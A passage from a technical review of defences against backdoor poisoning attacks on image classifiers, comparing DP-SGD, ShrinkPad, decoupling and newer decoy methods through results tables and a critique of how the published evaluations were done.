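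That check compares each class with the others, so it assumes that the attacker has a single target label. An attack on many labels at once could make the shift look normal, and Yang and colleagues leave this case for future work. If SCR flags images only in the target class, all its false alarms fall there, and a false-alarm rate of 1.96% over the whole of CIFAR-10 means losing roughly a fifth of that class's clean images. After retraining, accuracy on the target class averaged 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images. This difference barely shows in overall clean accuracy.

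## Direct comparisons on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and face images

The fullest direct comparison is by Huang and colleagues, who tested DP-SGD, ShrinkPad and their own decoupling defence on the same poisoned training sets. Decoupling learns image features without labels and then keeps only the labels that fit those features. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and the 30-class ImageNet subset, and a deeper network, DenseNet-121, for the 30 people from VGGFace2. The VGGFace2 training set had only 9,051 images.

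The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, both in per cent. The DP-SGD results are for the noise level with the widest gap between the two in each test. ShrinkPad shrank every image by 10% and always put the black margin at the bottom and right instead of choosing a random position.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | DP-SGD | ShrinkPad | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.92 / 100 | 44.24 / 14.56 | 90.32 / 10.34 | 92.41 / 0.96 |
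| CIFAR-10, Blended | 94.14 / 98.25 | 53.05 / 20.68 | 79.67 / 55.71 | 92.18 / 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.29 / 98.64 | 52.13 / 39.78 | 74.76 / 85.59 | 91.20 / 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent, limit 16, 1,250 images | 94.90 / 99.33 | 44.28 / 7.97 | 90.67 / 9.60 | 89.67 / 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent, limit 32, 1,250 images | 94.82 / 99.19 | 69.79 / 9.06 | 90.83 / 13.04 | 91.45 / 0.34 |
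| CIFAR-10, label-consistent, limit 16, 300 images | 95.34 / 92.20 | 82.25 / 4.30 | 90.59 / 10.22 | 91.88 / 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent, limit 32, 300 images | 94.94 / 97.69 | 82.27 / 9.23 | 90.48 / 11.47 | 90.04 / 0.15 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 80.23 / 90.49 | 51.43 / 25.40 | 66.08 / 45.61 | 80.99 / 0.26 |
| ImageNet, Blended | 82.07 / 95.57 | 55.12 / 84.17 | 64.47 / 4.20 | 81.63 / 0.16 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 80.98 / 96.22 | 20.72 / 54.12 | 63.74 / 3.58 | 82.05 / 0.33 |
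| VGGFace2, BadNets | 91.52 / 88.14 | 60.83 / 6.61 | 77.64 / 61.50 | 89.74 / 0.17 |
| VGGFace2, Blended | 93.35 / 98.94 | 81.90 / 93.63 | 79.18 / 75.61 | 93.29 / 0.09 |
| VGGFace2, WaNet | 91.41 / 98.75 | 54.04 / 30.85 | 78.62 / 30.13 | 89.32 / 0 |

The DP-SGD clean accuracy for 300 label-consistent images with a limit of 32 is uncertain. Huang and colleagues report 88.27% in their comparison but 82.27% for the same run in their noise sweep. The table uses the lower figure because the other label-consistent runs at that noise level scored between 81% and 83%.

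### Results by attack

With BadNets on CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad almost matched decoupling on clean accuracy (90.32% against 92.41%), but the attack succeeded on 10.34% of the 9,000 triggered images with ShrinkPad and 0.96% with decoupling. If a classifier with no backdoor spread its errors evenly, it would give the target label to about 1.1% of those images at ShrinkPad's clean accuracy and 0.8% at decoupling's. The 0.96% with decoupling could therefore be ordinary mistakes, but most of the 10.34% with ShrinkPad probably comes from the trigger. DP-SGD's attack success rate, 14.56%, was similar to ShrinkPad's, but its clean accuracy was less than half that of the other two.

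ShrinkPad was much weaker against BadNets on larger images, with attack success of 45.61% on ImageNet and 61.50% on faces. Trigger size may explain this. On CIFAR-10, shrinking moves a 2-by-2 square in the bottom right corner by three pixels, so it no longer touches its old position. The ImageNet trigger is a 32-by-32 logo, and wherever it sits, the shrunken logo still overlaps its old position by at least nine pixels in each direction, which may be enough for the network to recognise it.

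ShrinkPad worked well against Blended and WaNet on ImageNet but badly on CIFAR-10. With ShrinkPad, WaNet's attack success rate was 85.59% on CIFAR-10 and 3.58% on ImageNet. This is probably because the CIFAR-10 triggers, a picture overlay for Blended and a smooth bend for WaNet, survive shrinking better than the random noise and pixel-level jitter used on ImageNet. WaNet's result on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that ShrinkPad works against warping in general. In that test, clean accuracy also fell from 80.98% to 63.74%.

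The face results don't fit this explanation as well. Huang and colleagues say they kept the ImageNet attack settings, so these triggers should also have been fine-grained. But ShrinkPad left 75.61% attack success for Blended and 30.13% for WaNet. The different network may have learned a coarser trace of the patterns, though this is untested.

ShrinkPad's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depended on the attack, ranging from 74.76% for the WaNet model to 90.83% for one of the label-consistent models, although the method treats every clean image in the same way. The backdoor may be partly responsible. Shrinking distorts an image slightly, and a model that has learned to associate slight distortion with the label "cat" might mislabel shrunken clean images. Counting how many of them were labelled "cat" would test this.

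ShrinkPad had its best results against the label-consistent attack, which used the same square as BadNets. With 1,250 poisoned images and a perturbation limit of 16, its clean accuracy was 90.67%, compared with 89.67% for decoupling. ShrinkPad therefore classified 100 more of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, but the attack succeeded on about 860 more of the 9,000 triggered images than it did with decoupling. ShrinkPad's clean accuracy was also slightly higher than decoupling's with 300 poisoned images and a limit of 32.

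DP-SGD was most competitive against 300 label-consistent images. With a limit of 16, attack success was 4.30% with DP-SGD and 10.22% with ShrinkPad, but DP-SGD's clean accuracy was 8 points lower. Decoupling had higher clean accuracy and lower attack success than DP-SGD in every row.

Decoupling did reduce accuracy somewhat. Huang and colleagues reported a loss of less than 2% for the attacks that change labels, but they also reported CIFAR-10 losses of 2.5 points for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet. The largest loss was 5.2 points, in the label-consistent test where ShrinkPad did better. On ImageNet, decoupling was more accurate than the undefended model in two of three tests. This may be because it trained for longer. The undefended model trained for 90 epochs, while decoupling used 100 epochs for the features alone and another 80 to tune the whole network.

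### The value of trusted clean images

Huang and colleagues also tested neural cleanse and neural attention distillation (NAD), which could use 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10. Neural cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the model give many images the same label, then retrains the model to ignore that pattern. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images, then trains the original model to match the copy's internal responses.

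The next table averages the nine tests with BadNets, Blended and WaNet on the three datasets. All results are in per cent.

| Defence | Needs clean images | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.2 | 96.1 | 100 |
| DP-SGD | No | 52.6 | 41.1 | 93.6 |
| ShrinkPad | No | 74.9 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Neural cleanse | Yes | 88.9 | 51.8 | 99.3 |
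| NAD | Yes | 82.8 | 9.1 | 31.4 |
| Decoupling | No | 88.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

DP-SGD and ShrinkPad left almost the same average attack success, but DP-SGD lost about 37 points of clean accuracy and ShrinkPad about 14.

Clean images helped NAD much more than they helped neural cleanse. Neural cleanse worked well when it could reconstruct the trigger, as with BadNets on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 94.25% and attack success fell to 2.33%. WaNet's trigger is a warp, which has no fixed pattern to reconstruct, and the attack still succeeded on more than 95% of triggered images on every dataset after neural cleanse.

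NAD reduced the success rate of every attack, but its results depended heavily on the weight given to matching the copy. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, a weight of 500 gave 92.96% clean accuracy and 27.74% attack success. A weight of 5,000 lowered attack success to 0.40%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 19.91%. Huang and colleagues chose 1,500, which gave 90.47% clean accuracy and 1.20% attack success.

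### DP-SGD beside other training defences

*Training with More Confidence* (2022) compares DP-SGD with NAD, two detection methods and a new defence, NONE. During training, NONE looks for neurons whose responses split into two distinct groups, a pattern the paper links to backdoors. It removes the training images behind the unusual responses, resets those neurons to fresh starting values and continues training.

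The experiments include BadNets with a single target label and a variant whose target depends on the image's true label. These are the ResNet-18 results, again as clean accuracy and attack success in per cent.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | DP-SGD | NAD | Activation clustering | Anti-backdoor learning | NONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one target | 94.1 / 100 | 52.3 / 100.0 | 88.7 / 1.3 | 89.6 / 57.4 | 92.4 / 1.7 | 93.6 / 1.1 |
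| CIFAR-10, label-dependent target | 94.4 / 92.0 | 52.2 / 12.2 | 88.2 / 1.5 | 92.7 / 5.3 | 83.8 / 83.5 | 93.1 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 94.7 / 83.4 | 54.0 / 11.0 | 90.7 / 60.7 | 88.0 / 65.9 | 87.3 / 2.2 | 94.0 / 2.1 |
| GTSRB, one target | 96.7 / 99.8 | 55.7 / 90.9 | 96.0 / 13.2 | 94.6 / 98.6 | 96.2 / 0.9 | 96.4 / 0.8 |
| GTSRB, label-dependent target | 96.9 / 97.4 | 60.6 / 6.6 | 95.5 / 11.1 | 95.7 / 1.2 | 90.2 / 93.9 | 96.6 / 0.9 |
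| ImageNet-10, one target | 89.8 / 99.1 | 40.3 / 29.6 | 86.3 / 25.9 | 82.4 / 98.4 | 83.7 / 6.8 | 86.3 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet-10, label-dependent target | 88.9 / 59.8 | 44.6 / 8.0 | 85.8 / 15.8 | 79.4 / 23.4 | 81.3 / 50.5 | 84.7 / 6.6 |

These results support the idea that Du and colleagues' label scheme helped DP-SGD remove their backdoor on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD's clean accuracy in these tests was about 52% under both label schemes, but the attack success rate was 99.99% with a single target label and 12.17% when the target depended on the image's original label. The difference was similar on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. DP-SGD therefore seems much more effective when the trigger doesn't always lead to the same label.

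DP-SGD also removed a single-target backdoor on MNIST, leaving 0.13% attack success on a ResNet-18, so the label scheme isn't the whole explanation. The trigger was a single pixel, and either this weak trigger or the easy task could have helped.

Across all the attacks and networks in the paper, the average attack success rate was 30.32% with DP-SGD, the second lowest after the NONE defence (1.91%). It was 34.08% with NAD, 45.45% with activation clustering and 68.60% with anti-backdoor learning. DP-SGD did better than these last three methods on this measure, but they usually kept far more clean accuracy.

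The detection methods also failed in some tests. Anti-backdoor learning left attack success at 83.48% on CIFAR-10 with label-dependent targets. *Training with More Confidence* suggests this may be because networks learn this attack slowly. NONE failed against large patches. On CIFAR-10, it left attack success at 1.07% with a 3-by-3 patch, 32.27% with a 15-by-15 patch and 99.82% with a 20-by-20 patch, which covers 39% of the image.

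The paper also tests natural backdoors, which are patterns that fool a model trained on unaltered data. For a small network on CIFAR-10, such patterns succeeded 87.62% of the time without a defence. With DP-SGD, they succeeded 98.85% of the time at C = 4 and σ = 0.1, and 87.22% at C = 1 and σ = 0.5. DP-SGD didn't help, possibly because there were no poisoned images whose influence it could limit.

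DP-SGD looks better in tests with fewer poisoned images. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues ran eight attacks that leave labels correct, each with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. DP-SGD reduced attack success rates to 12–18%, with clean accuracy of 75–78%. The success rate of their own attack fell from 93% to 12%. These rates include images that already belong to the target class, so even a model with no backdoor would score about 10%.

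Fine-tuning on clean data did better than DP-SGD on both measures, with attack success of 10% to 13% and clean accuracy of 85% to 90%. Adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately perturbed images, had similar attack success to DP-SGD, and its clean accuracy was 83% to 85%. So even where DP-SGD removed most of the backdoor, other methods did so while losing less accuracy.

Yu and colleagues then designed the trigger to account for DP-SGD, which raised their attack's success rate from 12% to 52%, at a clean accuracy of 80%. An attacker who expects DP-SGD can therefore recover much of the backdoor's effectiveness without poisoning more images.

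### Decoy defences and current results

Two recent defences give the model a decoy. Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, have the defender plant a second, stronger backdoor:

1. Take a set of clean images equal to 10% of the training set, add the defender's own trigger and raise each label by one.
2. Train on these images together with the suspect data.
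3. Add the defender's trigger to every test image, and lower the predicted label by one to get the final answer.

The defender's trigger uses pixel values outside the range of a normal image, so an attacker can't copy it into a photograph. When both triggers are present, the defender's trigger is meant to override the attacker's.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead add a small, shallow side branch to the network, which learns a repeated trigger faster than it learns varied objects. Extra loss terms keep the trigger in the side branch and push the main network towards different predictions. After training, the defender deletes the branch. This method needs no clean images.

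Both papers tested their methods on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues used seven attacks, a 5% poisoning rate and a variant of ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues used ten attacks, mostly with a 10% poisoning rate, and an ordinary ResNet-18. The table gives average clean accuracy and attack success in per cent.

| Defence | Wei and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 / 95.0 | 94.5 / 94.5 |
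| Activation clustering | 90.2 / 92.5 | – |
| Spectral signatures | 90.9 / 91.6 | – |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 64.1 / 42.2 | 83.7 / 28.2 |
| NAD | – | 88.6 / 10.3 |
| Decoupling | 76.6 / 59.9 | 88.0 / 21.2 |
| Progressive isolation (PIPD) | – | 91.3 / 5.3 |
| Defensive backdoor | 91.4 / 0.7 | 81.7 / 1.5 |
| Decoy shortcut | – | 93.4 / 0.4 |

Decoupling scored much worse in Zhu and colleagues' experiments than in Huang and colleagues', partly because the attacks were different. It left between 0.11% and 3.78% attack success for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Average attack success was higher mainly because Narcissus and PCBA, which keep labels correct, succeeded on 73.58% and 87.14% of triggered images. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Blended succeeded on 99.99% of triggered images despite decoupling, although its overlay was twice as strong as in Huang and colleagues' tests.

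In Wei and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, some detectors did badly when poisoned images outnumbered clean ones in the target class. Each of the 200 classes makes up 0.5% of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 5% the target class contains about ten poisoned images for every clean one. With activation clustering and spectral signatures, the attack success rate remained above 97% on average, while the defensive backdoor reduced it to almost zero.

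Accuracy on unpoisoned data matters too, since a defender rarely knows whether an attack has taken place. Zhu and colleagues trained a small residual network on clean CIFAR-10 data and reached 91.19% accuracy with ordinary training, 90.37% with the decoy shortcut, 85.92% with PIPD, 70.35% with anti-backdoor learning and 70.10% with decoupling. They attribute the losses to defences that always treat some images as poisoned. This fits anti-backdoor learning, which would unlearn clean images, but doesn't explain decoupling's result as easily. Decoupling removes half the labels whether or not the data is poisoned, yet the same network reached 86.94% with it when the data contained BadNets images.

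The decoy shortcut depends on a side branch of the right size. On the small network, WaNet's success rate fell to 1.33% with two blocks, but was 81.71% with one and 80.41% with three. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't use clean accuracy to tell which size worked, because it was between 88% and 89% for all three. Zhu and colleagues offer a rule for choosing the size from the main network's structure, and the good results in the table come from branches sized by that rule.

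Zhu and colleagues' comparison includes ten rival defences and Wei and colleagues' main comparison includes five, but neither includes DP-SGD or ShrinkPad. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) still used DP-SGD and anti-backdoor learning as its two representative training-time defences. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) compares newer methods. Its own defence, HARVEY, first learns the backdoor, on the grounds that this is easier than learning the real task. HARVEY kept attack success below 2%, while decoupling failed completely in one set of tests.

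ShrinkPad is still a baseline for methods that clean test images, such as those of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy and of Miah and Bi. But these papers and the ones on training defences mostly use different models and settings, so their figures can't be used to compare ShrinkPad precisely with the newest retraining methods.

### Computing costs

The decoy papers also timed several defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives seconds, with the multiple of ordinary training time in brackets.

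| Method | Wei and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 919 (1.0) | 1,052 (1.0) |
| Activation clustering | 658 (0.7) | – |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 1,805 (2.0) | – |
| Spectral signatures | 2,278 (2.5) | – |
| Decoupling | 8,351 (9.1) | 13,691 (13.0) |
| Defensive backdoor | 1,853 (2.0) | 3,360 (3.2) |
| Decoy shortcut | – | 1,332 (1.3) |

Activation clustering looks faster than ordinary training, but its time probably leaves out the first training run, which it needs to obtain the features.

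Decoupling is slow because it trains the network twice. By Huang and colleagues' estimates for each stage, their CIFAR-10 schedule takes about as long as 790 ordinary epochs, or four times the usual 200. Later studies measured training times two to three times higher than that, perhaps because they used longer schedules or less efficient code.

DP-SGD is resource-intensive mainly because it computes a separate gradient for every image. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and a batch of 128, storing these gradients takes about 5.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Huang and colleagues needed a 32-gigabyte graphics card to run DP-SGD on the face images, while an 11-gigabyte card was enough for the other baselines.

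The running time of DP-SGD depends on how much of the network it trains. Du and colleagues' figure of up to 80 times longer per epoch would make it far slower than decoupling, but Razmi and colleagues needed only 140 seconds to train a classifier on frozen features. Trying several noise levels multiplies the total training time, since each requires a new run.

ShrinkPad needs no training and takes about 3 to 5 milliseconds per test image in Ahlers and colleagues' measurements. At 4 milliseconds, its total running time would match the extra training time for decoupling after roughly two to three million images. The comparison is rough because the studies used different hardware, but it suggests that ShrinkPad adds far less total time for a model with little traffic. For a heavily used model, decoupling could add less because it doesn't slow down predictions.

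## Re-evaluations: how far the published costs can be trusted

Most of the accuracy losses reported so far come from single runs on poisoned models, often by the developers of a competing defence. Two recent studies tested how reliable such figures are. One ran many defences under the same settings, and the other applied each defence to a model without a backdoor. Neither study tested DP-SGD or ShrinkPad, but both affect how far the published results for these methods can be trusted.

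### A review of 183 defence papers

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who knew about the defence, and about 5% of the papers gave running times.

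Only 48% of the reviewed papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy, although 65% and 80% reported attack success. Most papers also did not report the defence's effect on an unattacked model. Du and colleagues' paper on DP-SGD is among the few in the review that did not compare its method with any other defence.

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet, using four network architectures. The defences included spectral signatures, anti-backdoor learning, and two methods that look for clean training images before training starts, incompatibility clustering and Metasift. Decoupling was not tested. The table gives percentages averaged over attacks and architectures. A dash means the defence did not finish in time.

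| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poisoning: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, 5% poisoned: clean accuracy / attack success | ImageNet, 5% poisoned: clean accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 55.0 / 79.6 | 15.5 / 97.7 |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2 | 66.7 / 80.0 | – |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 71.1 / 0.5 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| Defensive backdoor | 71.6 | 62.2 / 22.0 | – |

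The defences ranked very differently across datasets. NAD and the defensive backdoor did best on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but NAD reduced the ImageNet models to chance accuracy. Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, and it was nearly useless on CIFAR-100. NAD's 50% attack success rate on ImageNet probably has little to do with triggers. A model that gives every image the same label has an attack success rate of either 0% or 100%, so the average would be 50% if half of the ruined models gave every image the target label.

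Even without poisoning, all five defences in the table lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, where undefended models averaged 79.9%. Spectral signatures cost about 11 points.

The same poisoning rate also makes up a larger share of the target class on CIFAR-100, because each class has only 500 training images. At a rate of 5%, the attacker adds 2,500 mislabelled images to one class, so poisoned images outnumber clean ones by about five to one. Tran and colleagues' theorem for spectral signatures requires poisoned images to be a minority in the target class. This fits the results, as attack success after spectral signatures rose from 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95.3% at 20%.

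These experiments probably make some defences look worse than they are. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and acknowledge that tuning could have improved the results. Their average attack success rates also include weak attacks. WaNet, for example, succeeded on fewer than half of the triggered CIFAR-100 images even without a defence, so a low rate after a defence isn't always due to the defence. The results are good evidence that defences don't transfer reliably between datasets, but a poor basis for ranking the defences.

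### Comparing a defence with a clean twin

The published cost of a defence is usually the poisoned model's clean accuracy before the defence minus its accuracy afterwards. This figure combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the damage that the defence would do to any model. It also depends on how well the poisoned model was trained. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measure the general damage separately:

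1. Train a network on the poisoned data and check that the backdoor works.
2. Train a twin with the same architecture, schedule and random seed, but with the original images and labels in place of the poisoned ones.
3. Check that the trigger succeeds on less than 5% of images when shown to the twin.
4. Apply the same defence, with the same settings, to both networks.
5. Measure each network's clean accuracy before and after.

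The twin's loss is called the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. Most of the twins were trained on ten poisoned images out of 50,000, because the BackdoorBench software doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. The check in step 3 is necessary because ten Blended images were enough to raise attack success to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for a network trained without the trigger. Xu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned images to one in that case.

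In the BadNets experiment on CIFAR-10, the poisoned network had a clean accuracy of 91.64% and the twin 93.71%. Fine-tuning on clean images lowered the poisoned network's accuracy by 1.01 points and the twin's by 0.13. The next table shows how many points of accuracy were lost with each of eight defences, averaged over up to eleven random seeds. Negative numbers are gains.

| Defence | How it works | Poisoned network, BadNets | Twin, BadNets | Twin, WaNet |
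|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 | −1.99 |
| NAD | Fine-tunes, then matches internal responses | 2.10 | 0.33 | −1.85 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes inactive channels, then fine-tunes | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.68 |
| Neural cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger, then unlearns it | 1.53 | 1.31 | – |
| SAU | Unlearns artificial perturbations | 1.39 | 2.70 | −0.15 |
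| ANP | Switches off sensitive neurons | 6.50 | 2.49 | 1.78 |
| I-BAU | Unlearns artificial perturbations | 3.85 | 5.70 | 0.23 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Isolates and unlearns suspect images | 9.4 | 33.2 | 27.8 |

All eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy in the BadNets experiment. SAU lowered it by almost twice as much as it lowered the poisoned network's, so the published figure understates the accuracy drop for someone whose data was clean. If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected drop is p times the drop on the poisoned network plus (1 − p) times the drop on the twin. For I-BAU at p = 0.1, this is 5.5 points rather than the published 3.85.

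Anti-backdoor learning ruined 41 of 50 twins across several attacks. By contrast, Abad and colleagues found no loss when they ran it on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, where average accuracy was 79.9% with or without the defence. They don't discuss this result, but their runs may have skipped the unlearning step when there was no attack.

Xu and colleagues show that the difference between the two losses isn't the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the poisoned network starts about two points lower and this gap alone can change how much accuracy the defence takes away. They lowered the accuracy of clean networks by training on some wrong labels or on fewer images. Fine-tuning and pruning recovered most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels but not the accuracy lost to missing images. The loss due to removal therefore can't be calculated from these four accuracies, so Xu and colleagues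 report the tare beside the published cost without subtracting it.

### An unfinished training schedule

The gains in the WaNet column come from a setting in BackdoorBench. Networks normally train with a learning rate that falls over time, and much of their accuracy can depend on this. For WaNet and two other attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first drop for epoch 100, when training ends. The poisoned networks are therefore undertrained, and a defence that includes further training can raise their accuracy.

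Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows the twin's accuracy before any defence and the average accuracy it loses to fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original setting) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls | 94.18 | 0.78 |
| BadNets | Falls (original setting) | 93.71 | 0.50 |
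| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09 | −2.08 |

In all 44 comparisons, whether the defence appeared to lower or raise clean accuracy depended on the training schedule, regardless of which attack's settings the twin used. Further training brings these networks to roughly the same accuracy regardless of their starting accuracy, so a network that starts with low accuracy seems to benefit from the defence.

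Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers in full and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on the undertrained networks. A third, Wei and colleagues' paper on the defensive backdoor, reports an average accuracy gain on Tiny ImageNet that disappears if the average leaves out WaNet and one of the other affected attacks.

### What carries over to DP-SGD and ShrinkPad

For each attack, Huang and colleagues measure every defence against the same starting accuracy, so the order of the defences doesn't depend on how well the undefended network was trained. Comparing accuracy losses between attacks is less reliable, because the starting accuracies may differ for reasons unrelated to the defence.

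A twin test for ShrinkPad would be easy, since the tester would only need to shrink and pad the test images for a network trained on clean data and count the additional errors. The result could explain why ShrinkPad lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points against BadNets and label-consistent attacks on CIFAR-10 but by almost 20 against WaNet. If the network trained on clean data lost only 4 points, most of the WaNet loss would come from an interaction with the backdoor. ShrinkPad involves no further training, so it can't gain accuracy by training an undertrained network further.

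DP-SGD needs a different comparison because it replaces ordinary training instead of repairing a finished network. The tester would train two copies of the same network on clean data, one with DP-SGD and one with ordinary training. De and colleagues' results come close to this. Their loss of about 15 points on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 suggests that a large part of DP-SGD's accuracy loss occurs even without an attack.

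The sizes of the losses in Xu and colleagues' tables don't transfer to differentially private training or input shrinking, but their standard for a successful defence helps to interpret the earlier results. They count a backdoor as removed only if attack success is at most 5% and clean accuracy is within 20 points of the undefended network's. The second condition excludes defences that stop the attack but leave the network too inaccurate to use.

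In Huang and colleagues' 13 tests, DP-SGD met this standard once, ShrinkPad twice and decoupling every time. DP-SGD succeeded against 300 label-consistent images on CIFAR-10. ShrinkPad succeeded against the fine-grained Blended and WaNet triggers on ImageNet, but lost more than 17 points of clean accuracy in both tests. ShrinkPad would also have met the standard in all six of Li and colleagues' original four-pixel tests, which used random padding.

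### How Huang and colleagues chose the noise

Huang and colleagues chose the amount of DP-SGD noise that maximised clean accuracy minus attack success. This score gives the two equal weight, which leads to some odd choices.

A classifier that guesses at random among K labels is right with probability 1/K and gives a triggered image the target label with probability 1/K, so its score is zero. In three of the 13 tests, the best DP-SGD setting scored far below zero.

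| Test | Noise chosen | DP-SGD | No defence | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Blended | σ = 0 | −29.1 | −13.5 | 0 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | σ = 0.7 | −33.4 | −15.2 | 0 |
| VGGFace2, Blended | σ = 0.01 | −11.7 | −5.6 | 0 |

In the ImageNet Blended test, the chosen setting had a clean accuracy of 55.12% and an attack success rate of 84.17%. It used no noise, so the result listed under DP-SGD was for clipping alone and came with no privacy guarantee. Guessing at random or leaving the model undefended would each have received a better score.

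The rule led to the opposite choice for WaNet on ImageNet. Going from no noise to σ = 0.7 lowered attack success by 42 points and clean accuracy by 33, so it improved the score. But neither setting would be useful to a defender, because the trigger still worked more than half the time even with noise, and the noisy model classified only 20.72% of ordinary images correctly.

Huang and colleagues also departed from the rule once, without explaining why. For BadNets on ImageNet, they report the result for σ = 0.1 in their main comparison, although it scored 26.0 and σ = 0.3 scored 31.8. The σ = 0.1 result has higher clean accuracy (51.43% versus 39.33%) but also a higher attack success rate (25.40% versus 7.49%).

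BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating has a similar problem. It adds one to the fall in attack success, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy and halves the result, counting a rise in either as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. For the Blended attack on ImageNet, random guessing would score 0.57 and Huang and colleagues' chosen DP-SGD setting would score 0.42.

Suppose instead that a defender without the trigger accepts a loss of up to 15 points of clean accuracy and uses as much noise as this allows. The defender would choose σ = 0.05 in all seven CIFAR-10 tests. DP-SGD would then lose 13 to 14 points and leave attack success above 80% in the five tests with at least 1,250 poisoned images, but below 10% in the two with 300. On VGGFace2, attack success would be above 80% for all three attacks. On ImageNet, no setting stays within the 15-point limit.

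Huang and colleagues' rule therefore made DP-SGD look better at removing backdoors than it would be in practice, and also more damaging to clean accuracy than a cautious defender would allow. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect for ANP, which is usually implemented so that the amount of pruning is chosen based on attack success. When they used a rule that a real defender could follow, the BadNets twin's loss of clean accuracy under ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

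### Other sources of bias

Developers have an incentive to put more effort into their own method than into the baselines. Huang and colleagues tried nine noise levels for DP-SGD and used default settings for decoupling, their own method, but they tuned none of DP-SGD's other settings. De and colleagues' work suggests that leaving those settings untuned can lower accuracy by tens of points. Rivalry is less likely to have affected the ShrinkPad results, since Yiming Li co-authored both the ShrinkPad and decoupling papers. Even so, Huang and colleagues tried only one shrink size.

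Results from a single run can also be misleading. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times and found that clean accuracy was mostly stable, while attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Sometimes the attack itself fails. Xu and colleagues trained WaNet networks with eleven seeds, and in three of those networks the backdoor worked on only 37% to 75% of triggered images. A researcher who tested a defence on only one of those three would credit it with part of the attack's own failure.

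Huang and colleagues used small image subsets in their tests. Their ImageNet test set had 1,500 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about two points from the choice of test images alone. Decoupling's apparent gains of about one point over the undefended models are within this margin. DP-SGD and ShrinkPad lost at least 14 points on the same images, far more than the margin.

Every attack in those tests used the same target label. Huang and colleagues tried the BadNets patch in five positions and four sizes, but only against decoupling, where attack success stayed below 1.5%. Moving the patch would have been an especially useful test of ShrinkPad, because their fixed padding hardly shifts a patch in the top left corner.

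The missing figures for recovered accuracy (the share of triggered images labelled correctly) matter most for DP-SGD. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, DP-SGD had an attack success rate of only 14.56%, but the model probably labelled fewer than half of the triggered images correctly. Abad and colleagues' review doesn't include recovered accuracy among the common measures, so the omission is not specific to one paper.

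### A fair comparison

A fair test would report a curve for each defence instead of a single chosen point. Clean accuracy would be on one axis and attack success on the other, with recovered accuracy plotted in the same way. Each defence has a setting that produces such a curve:

| Defence | Setting to vary | Comparison on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Noise multiplier, with the learning rate, batch size and clipping bound tuned at each level | DP-SGD against ordinary training |
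| ShrinkPad | Shrink size, with random padding | Shrunken against full-size test images |
| Detection and retraining | Share of images removed or stripped of labels | The full procedure against ordinary training |

The curves would show whether one defence is better at every level of clean accuracy or only at some levels. They would also let readers apply their own limit on lost accuracy. If the tester marks a recommended setting on each curve, it should be chosen without using the trigger, for example by allowing a loss of 5 percentage points of accuracy on held-out training images.

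Testers should evaluate all the defences on the same poisoned datasets. These should include small and large numbers of poisoned images, patches in several positions, image-wide triggers and attacks that keep the correct labels. At least one attacker should know which defence is in use. Testers should first confirm that each backdoor works without a defence, and should also count how often clean images from other classes receive the target label.

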